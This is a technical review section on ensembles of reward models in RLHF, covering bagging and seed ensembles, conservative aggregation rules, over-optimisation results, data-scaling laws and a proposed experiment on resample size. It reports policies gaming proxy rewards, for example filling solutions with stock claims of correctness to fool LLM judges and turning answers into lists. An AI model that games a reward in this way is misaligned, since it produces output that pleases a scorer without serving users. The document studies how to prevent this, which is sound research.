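Bagged language reward models normally start from one pretrained model, so the most similar ensembles are those whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed. Averaging over seeds reduces error from training randomness but not sampling error, because every member learns from the same comparisons. Ensembles with separate pretraining runs or different model families can also cancel errors that all members would share if only the comparisons were resampled.

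### Five reward models with different seeds

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. Their gold reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, ranked two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on these rankings. In a second version of the data, they flipped a random 25% of the rankings to imitate human annotators, who typically agree 60% to 75% of the time.

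They combined the five members' scores for a response in three ways:

- the mean, r̄;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus a variance penalty, r̄ − k·s², where s² is the variance of the five scores and k is a weight that the developer chooses.

Suppose a response deserves 0 points, but one of the five ensemble members gives it 5 and the other four give it 0. The mean score is 1, which overrates the response. The lowest score is 0. The variance is 4, so with k = 0.5 the variance-penalised score is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. If all five members instead give the response 1 point, the variance is 0 and all three rules overrate it by 1 point.

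With clean labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, none of the three rules led to over-optimisation under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). With 25% label noise, the gold score eventually declined under the mean but not under the two conservative rules. All three rules still ended with gold scores well above the average single reward model's, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, so the following table gives win rates with 25% label noise, meaning the share of prompts on which the ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's.

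| Optimisation method and proxy size | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n sampling, simple averaging accounts for most of the gain, even for the 44-million-parameter proxies, where optimising against the mean still led to over-optimisation. The penalty matters more in reinforcement learning, where a policy trained on the mean of the smallest proxies did no better than one trained on a single reward model.

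The reinforcement-learning runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, and moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules only reduced over-optimisation. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

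Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during these runs. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% when it maximised the penalised score. Maximising the mean therefore led the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed. Performance usually improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but hardly at all from four to five.

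The errors caused by the flipped labels are sampling error, because a new data set would have had different labels flipped. All five members learned from the same flipped labels, so averaging over seeds cannot cancel the errors they share as a result. In a bagged ensemble with full-size resamples, each flipped comparison would be missing from about a third of the members. The averaged score might then withstand optimisation better than it did here, but nobody has run that version of the experiment.

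The design favoured ensembles in another respect. The gold model itself supplied the labels and the flips were random, so the data contained no systematic annotator bias for the members to learn. The gold score also misses some faults that people would mind. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the two conservative rules gave more varied answers, but placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when the real distance is about 14 miles.

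### Separate pretraining runs

Bagging leaves the pretrained model's errors in every ensemble member. To test how much these errors matter, *Helping or Herding?* pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times on human preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of at most about one percentage point.

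The reward models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models (3 billion parameters) scored an average response at 0.67. When one model selected the best of 64 responses, it scored its choice at 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run but with different fine-tuning seeds scored that choice at 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs scored it at 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain over an average response therefore disappears with a new fine-tuning seed, and 24% with a new pretraining run. The remaining 76% is a mixture of real quality and errors shared by all the runs, which these scores cannot separate.

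The researchers then averaged either five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds from one pretraining run or one model from each of the five runs. They measured how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected responses above those of the starting policy.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
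| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Each summary is the best of 64 samples, and each dialogue response is the best of 32. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds added 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, and averaging over pretraining seeds added 2.5 to 5.8. The simple mean was usually the best aggregation rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

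In these results, five 770-million-parameter models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, did worse than one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and about equally well on dialogue. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on both tasks. A developer who can obtain a larger pretrained model may therefore gain more from it than from an ensemble of smaller ones. Coste and colleagues argue that a larger model may require expensive new pretraining, whereas fine-tuning several copies of an existing one is relatively cheap. They also found that ensembles still helped with the largest proxy reward model they tested.

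Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. The table below shows the larger reward model's average score for the resulting summaries as the KL penalty λ falls from 0.03 to 0.01. A lower penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

| Reward-model size | λ | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
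| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, the extra optimisation made the policy worse whichever ensemble it maximised. With the middle size, the policy still improved only when it maximised the pretraining ensemble. With the largest, the policy did not get worse, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores did not prevent the collapse at the smallest size. Coste and colleagues obtained better results with conservative rules of this kind.

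The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. A second evaluation, using a general language model not trained on those data, showed more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning. That model's preference for the trained policies fell as they moved further from the starting policy.

Some faults were common to every reward model in the ensemble, and averaging did not remove them. In assistant dialogue, about half of the responses were lists after optimisation, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. In a third task, where the reward measured whether a news summary agreed with its source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

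Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries with more copied text, and optimisation magnified that preference, which plausibly explains the growth in length and copying. A similar preference does not explain the lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Combining reward models from five pretraining runs did not remove any of these faults, so resampling the comparisons for models that share one pretraining run probably would not either. However, all five models learned from the same comparisons, so an error caused by an unlucky sample of comparisons would also have appeared in every one, and bagging can reduce that kind of error.

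### Evaluators from different model families

Rentschler and Roberts used a language model's own judgement as the reward instead of training a reward model. They showed the model a problem and a solution, asked it whether the answer was correct, and used the logarithm of its probability of saying "Yes" as the reward. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, which they trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from the known answers. With much longer training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with stock assertions that the answer had to be correct.

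They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the current policy and one fixed model each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the average reward rose. The policy had learned to produce formulaic justifications that most of the evaluators accepted.

Their average is fairly conservative, because averaging logarithms gives a dissenting evaluator extra influence. If three evaluators put the probability of a correct answer at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms gives only 0.31. The collapse therefore happened even though the aggregation rule gave weight to minority objections. The test was also severe in some respects, because the training objective had no KL penalty and one of the four evaluators changed along with the policy. Showing the evaluator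 the true answer in 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse, and showing it in 10% kept accuracy stable.

Afrin and Shihab studied conventional reward models under the milder pressure of best-of-32. Their first audit used a panel of two DeBERTa models, one Gemma-based model and one Mistral-based model. A Llama-based reward model outside the panel stood in for the gold reward. Averaging the panel's scores gave the same error variance as averaging about 1.5 independent judges. By their formula, this implies an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56, depending on which language model wrote the responses. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The true equivalent number may be somewhat higher, because noise in the Llama-based model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

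Going from one judge to this panel reduced how much the selected response's quality was overstated by 33% for one of the two language models and 46% for the other. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively. This comparison is only descriptive, because the single judge may have been better or worse than the judges added to it.

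A second audit avoids that problem by evaluating all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges on the same mathematics problems, with correctness as the gold reward. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel reduced overstatement by 0.107 points (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). Averaging therefore reduced overstatement more clearly than it improved the chosen answers.

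Selecting the candidate with the highest mean score from the panel gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Replacing the mean with the panel's lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting the judges by their error covariances gave 10.8%, a difference well within the statistical noise. The language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

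### Cheaper ways to combine reward models

Running five separate reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. WARM (weight averaged reward models; Ramé and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' weights instead of their scores. As with a linear reward model, this merges the ensemble into one model. For neural networks that stay close to a common starting point, the merged model's scores are close to the members' average, because the score is approximately linear in small changes to the weights. But the merged model gives only one score per response, so training can no longer penalise disagreement between members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also points out this trade-off.

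Another remedy is for the members to share most of one network. Barla and colleagues give each member a low-rank adapter about 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's size, so three members need under 5% more parameter storage than the base model alone. The members still disagree, but errors in the shared network affect all of them.

### How strongly should disagreement count?

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty from one formula. Suppose the uncertain reward r of a response has distribution p. An imagined adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but pays a price of λ · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. By the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, with h = −r/λ,

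E_Q r + λ · KL(Q ‖ p) ≥ −λ ln E_p exp(−r/λ),

and the two sides are equal for the worst possible Q. The right-hand side is the pessimistic reward. For an ensemble, E_p is the average over the members.

The formula approaches the mean as λ grows, because the penalty for altering p becomes too large, and approaches the lowest score as λ shrinks towards zero. If p is normal, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2λ). Hahami and colleagues set λ equal to the KL penalty on the policy so that k no longer needs tuning, though they acknowledge that the two quantities play different roles and need not be equal.

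The choice between the exact formula and the normal approximation matters when λ is small. For the earlier scores of four zeros and a 5, the exact formula gives 0.82 and the approximation 0.80 at λ = 10. At λ = 0.01, the KL penalty that worked for Coste and colleagues, the exact formula gives 0.002 and the approximation −199, far below any member's score. In the approximation, λ = 0.01 corresponds to k = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues found k = 0.5 best under best-of-n and reported their reinforcement-learning win rates with the same value. Hahami and colleagues warn that the approximation is too pessimistic for small λ, but still recommend it as the default because small ensembles contain too little information for a finer correction. With five members, even the variance estimate has a standard error of 71%.

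The formula also assumes that the spread of the scores measures the actual uncertainty. In a bagged ensemble, this spread depends on the resample size m, so a penalty tuned for one m is wrong for another. The correction below uses Buja and Stuetzle's measure of the strength of bagging, g, which is N/m for sampling with replacement and N/m − 1 for sampling without. This correction does not come from the papers on reward-model ensembles.

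Suppose the fitted score of a response is an average of one contribution from each comparison, and these contributions have variance v. The full-data score then has sampling variance v/N. A member's score varies around the full-data score with variance v/m if its m comparisons are drawn with replacement, and (v/m)(1 − m/N) if they are drawn without. In both cases the variance between members is g times the sampling variance. Standard bagging and half-size subagging have g = 1 and need no correction. For other resample sizes, the correction is to divide either the variance between members or k by g before applying the penalty.

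For example, if the sampling variance of a score is 0.02 and k is 5, the intended penalty is 0.1. With subsets of a tenth of the data, drawn without replacement, g is 9 and the variance between members is 0.18, so the penalty without the correction would be 0.9. A developer who reduced m and left k unchanged might then attribute an effect of the ninefold penalty to the small resamples. Penalties based on the standard deviation need to be divided by √g instead.

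Using the lowest score involves no weight to adjust, but the same problem arises. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. In the example, this gap is 0.16 points when g = 1 and 0.49 points when g = 9. Dividing the gap between the mean and the lowest score by √g, then subtracting the result from the mean, undoes the change.

Random seeds complicate the correction. If every member has its own seed, the variance between members is g times the sampling variance plus the variance due to seeds, which a large ensemble already averages away. In the news-article classifier that Jain and Bates studied, the data accounted for 0.37 times as much variation as the seeds did. At that ratio, the variance between members would be 3.7 times the sampling variance with g = 1, and 1.3 times with g = 9 after division by 9. A developer could estimate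 the seed variance and subtract it by training two members with different seeds on each resample. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, the disagreement came entirely from the seeds, so the penalty could help only to the extent that the average overrates the responses on which seeds disagree.

The correction is only approximate for learners that are far from linear. With the nearest-neighbour predictor that copies a noisy label, dividing the members' variance by g gives exactly twice the variance of the subagged average, for every subset size. If all the variance came from pairs of comparisons, the result would be 11 times too large when each member trains on a tenth of the data. It is therefore safer to start by dividing by g and then check the penalty against gold rewards.

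### Pessimism from parts of the data

Among recent methods, that of Barla and colleagues is the closest to penalised bagging. Its final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability that any member assigns to it. To sample exactly from this policy, one draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest adjusted probability divided by that member's own. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.1 over all responses, this takes about ten draws per accepted response. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree more. For their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster token-by-token approximation.

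A small experiment shows why the source of the pessimism can matter. Of three possible responses, the best made up 93% of those in the preference data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference policy. χ²PO, a competing method that penalises distance from the reference policy, chose a worse response because the reference policy rarely produces the best one. The ensemble's members, trained on separate parts of the data, agreed about the best response because it appeared many times in each part, and the ensemble chose it once there were enough data. Disagreement between members trained on different data can therefore show which responses the comparisons cover, even when the reference policy is a poor guide to this.

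Increasing the number of parts L leaves each member with less data and also makes the rule more pessimistic, because the members' scores spread out. If scores are approximately linear in the data and normally distributed, the scores of members trained on disjoint parts have a standard deviation √L times that of a model trained on all the data. The lowest score is then on average 0.8 full-data standard deviations below the mean for L = 2, 1.5 for L = 3 and 4.9 for L = 10. In a test with twenty possible responses, L = 3 worked best, and larger values slowed learning. If the rule used the average score minus an explicit penalty instead of the lowest score, one could choose the amount of data per member and the degree of pessimism separately. Barla and colleagues suggest that overlapping subsets might use the data more efficiently but did not test them. With overlapping subsets, the method would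 be subagging with a pessimistic aggregation rule.

### Errors on which all members agree

The main objection to all these rules is that they depend on members disagreeing about bad responses. Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot identify errors that all members share applies to any such rule. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement can be a weak guide even to errors that do vary between members. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that the lists and long summaries arise because an ensemble can indicate uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses while its members still extrapolate the same way far from the training data.

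One way round this is to measure how unusual a response is without relying on disagreement between several models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a single reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K problems, then tested it on those problems, on harder mathematics and on a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives best-of-n accuracy at the n where it was highest, then at n = 512.

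| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and much of it on BigBench-Hard. But on the two unfamiliar tasks, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. Much of the benefit there evidently came from giving less weight to a poor reward model. Typical answers may also tend to be correct on reasoning problems, which may not be true of open-ended writing.

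A penalty on unusual responses can also miss bad responses that look ordinary. About one in twelve responses in the dialogue data of *Helping or Herding?* was already a list, so such a penalty might have done little to stop the policy from turning half of its answers into lists.

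## Which resample size should a reward model use?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the resample size of a reward-model ensemble and measures gold reward under optimisation. Barla and colleagues come closest, but changing L, their number of parts, changes both the resample size and the ensemble size. The choice of m therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly experiments on how reward models improve with more data and how other bagged learners respond to smaller resamples.

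For an ensemble of five to ten fine-tuned models, that evidence supports starting with resamples of half the data, drawn without replacement. Smaller resamples need many more members and make most sense when the data set is large and many of its labels are wrong. If the members already differ in their random seeds, training each on all the data may work just as well.

### What a smaller data set costs

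A member trained on too few comparisons learns almost nothing. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size performed close to chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Above 2,000, all the models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up.

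They also checked whether the small data sets had simply provided too few training steps. A model that gives every comparison a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The average loss on held-out data was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. Repeating comparisons therefore helped much less than adding new ones, and the same is probably true of the duplicates in a bootstrap sample.

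Even a resample of a tenth is well above the threshold with 90,000 comparisons, but it is right at the threshold with 20,000. In Gleave and Irving's active-learning tests, each member learned from roughly 2,048 comparisons, which may be one reason their ensembles were of so little use.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of data size over a wider range. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and paired them off, giving 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained each proxy for a single pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any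 n.

For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of training comparisons and a and b are constants, explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, which was too close to √(ln M) to tell which fitted better. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. The pattern also held when random label noise reversed a third of the preferences, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

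The smooth curve also casts doubt on a universal threshold at 2,000 comparisons. The ten proxies behind each fit were evenly spaced in √(ln M), so about three had 2,000 comparisons or fewer.

### Why the gain grows so slowly

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy with KL budget D then cannot improve the average gold reward by more than

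σ · √( 2 · min{ D, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit in D follows from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, as in the KL bound on exploitation. The limit in M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so it can expect only an average reward from it. At best, it finds the highest of about 2pM normal variables, and that maximum grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

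Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses comes within a constant factor of this limit. For M = 300,000, that is 774 responses. If the labels are correct, these comparisons reveal the full ranking of those responses.

In this model, nothing can be learned about a response that appears in no comparison, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises to new responses. The parameter p only roughly represents that generalisation, so the support for the law comes mostly from how well it fits. The law also describes only the height of the peak in gold reward, not how quickly gold reward falls afterwards, which is what bagging is meant to improve.

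### The loss for a single member

If M is the number of comparisons a member is trained on, using only a fraction f of the data lowers ln M by ln(1/f), which is 0.69 for half the data and 2.3 for a tenth. With a full dataset of 100,000 comparisons, ln M is 11.5. If the attainable gain is proportional to √(ln M), training on half the data reduces it by 3% and training on a tenth reduces it by 11%.

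This may be too optimistic. The fitted curve has an intercept, so the gain need not be proportional to √(ln M). At the extreme, a proxy trained on 600 comparisons, all from two prompts, would achieve no gain. The theory also suggests a larger loss. With p = 1, the data limit for 300,000 comparisons is 13.3 nats, but best-of-8,192 uses only 8.0, so more data would have made no difference in the upper part of the range. Data would be the limiting factor throughout the range only if p were about 0.5% or less. The table shows what each assumption implies for a data set of 100,000 comparisons.

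| Assumption about the attainable gain | Loss with half the data | Loss with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √(ln M) | 3% | 11% |
| Proportional to √(ln(1 + 2pM)), with p = 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| a + b√(ln M), with no gain at M = 600 | 12% | 41% |

These losses apply to one member used alone. An ensemble draws on more of the data than any one member does, so a large enough ensemble should lose less. In the earlier linear example with 90,000 ratings, reducing the subsets from 45,000 to 1,000 ratings lowered the gold gain by less than 1% for a very large ensemble and by 42% for an ensemble of ten.

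### Wrong labels favour smaller resamples

Smaller resamples can still help if many labels are wrong. In *Small margin ensembles can be robust to class-label noise*, Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2015) bagged 500 decision trees on each of 25 classification data sets, drawing resamples of 10% to 100% of the data with replacement. They changed up to 20% of the training labels at random and tested on clean labels. They did the same with random forests, in which each split of a tree considers only a random subset of the input variables. The table shows the number of data sets on which a smaller resample did significantly better or worse than m = N.

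| m/N | Bagging, clean labels | Bagging, 20% wrong | Random forest, clean labels | Random forest, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 better, 11 worse | 20 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 23 worse | 8 better, 11 worse |
| 0.2 | 15 better, 7 worse | 21 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 21 worse | 11 better, 9 worse |
| 0.4 | 13 better, 4 worse | 18 better, 1 worse | 2 better, 9 worse | 9 better, 6 worse |
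| 0.6 | 13 better, 0 worse | 14 better, 0 worse | 5 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 3 worse |

Sabzevari and colleagues explain the benefit by considering a single mislabelled example. Trees trained on the example reproduce its wrong label nearby, while the other trees follow the correctly labelled neighbours. Once fewer than half of the trees train on the example, the majority vote gives the correct label, which is the same 50% threshold that Hall and Samworth found for nearest neighbours. When rewards are averaged instead, the influence of a mislabelled comparison falls gradually as fewer members train on it.

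Preference data are noisy enough for this to matter, since annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of the comparisons. But the benefit may be smaller for reward models, for two reasons. First, Sabzevari and colleagues grew each tree until it fitted its training labels, whereas developers often train a reward model for only one pass over the data, which leaves less time to memorise individual errors. Second, the trees in a random forest already differ because of the random choice of variables, and small resamples mostly made random forests worse when the labels were clean. Reward models trained with different random seeds also already differ.

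For ordinary bagging, a resample fraction of 0.6 was the safest of the smaller sizes, with no significant losses at any noise level. Under the matching rule for smooth statistics, this corresponds to a fraction of about 0.38 without replacement, slightly below the 0.5 used in half-size subagging.

### Tuning m on the training data

For other learners, statisticians usually choose the resample size m by estimating the prediction error at several values. The out-of-bag error is one estimate that takes little compute. For each comparison, they average the predictions of only the members that did not train on it and check the result against the label. Sabzevari and colleagues cite 2010 work by Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez, who used this method to find good resample sizes for bagging.

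When the ensemble is small, out-of-bag estimates are biased towards smaller resamples. If B = 10, an average of 3.7 members are trained without a given comparison when m = N, but 9 are when m = N/10, so the estimate for the smaller resample comes from a larger ensemble. Using the same number of these members for every m removes this bias. With B = 5 and m = N, about 10% of the comparisons appear in every resample and have no out-of-bag prediction.

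Generalised cross-validation needs no held-out data. It divides the training error by (1 − effective parameters/N)² to correct for how flexibly the model fits. Du and colleagues proved that, for very large ridge ensembles, it estimates the prediction error correctly in large samples at every subsample size. They also proved that it can fail for an ensemble of two, although about ten members were enough in their experiments. Their results are for linear models with squared loss, so they could guide the choice of m for a final layer trained on frozen features, but not for a network trained end to end.

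For a linear final layer, the best subsets may be very small. Koriyama and colleagues found that the optimal subset can have fewer data points than features, even when the full data set has more data points than features. As in the earlier linear example, subsets this small are only suitable for a very large ensemble.

### Why held-out accuracy can pick the wrong size

All these methods estimate the error on comparisons like those in the training data. But when a policy searches for high scores, the result depends on the reward model's error on much rarer responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of an unusual type that the reward model overrates. A held-out pair contains such a response 0.2% of the time, but a set of 1,000 candidates contains at least one 63% of the time.

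Suppose that a smaller m raises accuracy on pairs with an odd response from 20% to 80% and lowers it on all other pairs by half a percentage point. The improvement adds only 0.12 points to overall accuracy, so held-out accuracy would favour the larger m. Even without the loss on other pairs, a test on 10,000 comparisons could not detect the improvement, because the standard error is about 0.4 points. If 25% of the test labels are flipped at random, the improvement is even harder to detect, because the measured difference in accuracy is half the true difference.

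The held-out loss also has the problem that it depends on the scale of the scores, which small resamples can change with little effect on the ranking of the responses. When Gao and colleagues compare reward models, they avoid this problem by rescaling each model's scores to minimise the validation loss. The same correction would make the losses for different values of m comparable.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are about equally robust, whether that loss comes from more parameters or more data, but they tested only single models. In *Helping or Herding?*, 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy disagreed considerably about the responses that one of them had selected. It seems reasonable to use the held-out loss to rule out values of m that are clearly too small, and then choose among the rest by the gold reward of selected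 responses.

That second step need not be very expensive. A developer can draw one pool of responses per prompt, find the response that each candidate ensemble scores highest, and collect new labels only for those responses. Testing five values of m on 500 prompts requires at most 2,500 ratings, and fewer when ensembles select the same response.

### Comparisons, prompts or annotators?

Bagging is meant to imitate the variation between independent data sets, but comparisons are often not independent. If an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking yields six comparisons that all share any peculiarity of that prompt. In the data of Aouad and colleagues, each prompt has 300 comparisons.

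Suppose that a reward score is an average of contributions from all the comparisons, and that two contributions from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05. With 300 comparisons per prompt, the sampling variance is about 16 times (1 + 299 × 0.05) what it would be if the comparisons were independent. The 300,000 comparisons therefore give about the same precision as 19,000 independent ones.

Resampling individual comparisons misses this extra variance. A random half of the data would contain about 150 comparisons from every prompt, so every member would learn the same peculiarities of each prompt and averaging would not remove them. The disagreement between members would also understate the sampling variance about 16-fold, making a penalty based on it far too small. Drawing whole prompts, with all their comparisons, solves both problems. Out-of-bag estimates for a prompt should likewise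 use only members that were not trained on it.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the losses estimated from their scaling law are for a member trained on fewer prompts. The loss might be smaller for a member trained on a tenth of the comparisons for every prompt. In data sets with one comparison per prompt, resampling prompts is the same as resampling comparisons.

Annotators can be the right unit to resample if a few people supply much of the data. Suppose one of 20 annotators unusually favours bullet points. If each member trains on labels from ten annotators chosen at random, about half the members train without that person's labels. The unit to resample is whatever would change if someone collected the data again. If both the prompts and the annotators would change, one can draw half of each and keep only the comparisons whose prompt and annotator were both drawn,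 but each member then gets only about a quarter of the data.

### The cost of B models

For a single pass through the data, training B members on m of the N examples each takes B · m/N times as much compute as training one model on all N. Ten members with a tenth of the data each therefore take no more compute to train than one full model. Smaller resamples don't reduce the compute needed for scoring, because every response must still pass through all ten members.

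Small resamples also leave much of the data unused unless the ensemble is large. Ten random subsets, each a tenth of the data, contain only 65% of the comparisons between them. Covering 99% takes 7 members at m = N/2, 44 at m = N/10 and 459 at m = N/100. One remedy is to shuffle the data, cut it into equal parts and train one member on each part, then reshuffle for the next round of members. Ten members trained on a tenth each then use every comparison exactly once.

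Ensemble members can need much less compute if they share most of a network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three linear output heads led to about the same gold reward under reinforcement learning as three separate reward models. The shared model needed only one pass through the data, compared with three for the separate models.

One can bag reward heads that share a network by computing each head's loss only on its own set of comparisons. But if that network trains on all the comparisons, its sampling error is the same for every head. Low-rank adapters throughout the network let resampling affect more of the model, but they require more compute.

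### An experiment to settle the question

The gold-and-proxy set-up can test resample sizes directly. A large gold reward model would label 100,000 comparisons, each with a different prompt. Doing this five times, with new prompts and responses each time, would produce five independent data sets. Several data sets are needed to measure sampling error.

The experiment should have two versions, each with 25% of the comparisons mislabelled. In one the errors are random, and in the other they always favour the longer response. Bagging should help with the random errors but do little about the preference for length.

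| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Resample fraction m/N, without replacement | 0.02, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Ensemble size B | 1, 4, 16, 64 |
| Best-of-n | n from 1 to 8,192 (up to 8 nats) |
| Reinforcement learning | 10, 30 and 100 nats |

The smallest fraction gives each member 2,000 comparisons, which would test the threshold of Gao and colleagues. At a fraction of 1, the members differ only in their seeds, so this ensemble is the main control. Members of the other ensembles should each have their own seed too. For each data set and label type, training 64 members at every fraction takes as much compute as about 120 full training runs, which is feasible for proxies with a few hundred million parameters. Averaging smaller groups of the same members covers the other values of B. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per run, so it could be limited to fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with 4 and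 16 members.

For best-of-n, there is no need to draw new candidates for each n. Coste and colleagues describe an estimator that reuses one pool of P responses. After sorting them by proxy score, the response in position i from the bottom is the highest of n random draws with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(P, n).

Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives the average over all possible sets of n candidates. If the difference in gold reward between two ensembles' choices has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, detecting an average difference of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 800 prompts. With 128 prompts, the smallest average difference detectable with the same probability is about 0.25.

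Three further controls would help to explain any benefit:

- An ensemble whose members all train on the same half of the data with different seeds would separate the effect of varying the data from that of having less of it.
- A single larger model that takes as much compute to run as the ensemble would show whether the ensemble is worth its cost.
- A single model of the original size with a carefully tuned weight penalty would show whether bagging is only an expensive form of regularisation.

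The main comparison should use the plain average of the members' scores, because the strength of a penalty on disagreement would change with the resample size m. It should measure the gold reward at a fixed divergence rather than the overstatement, which can fall merely because the scores shrink. Experimenters should choose m on some of the data sets and test it on the others, to avoid picking a value that did well by chance.

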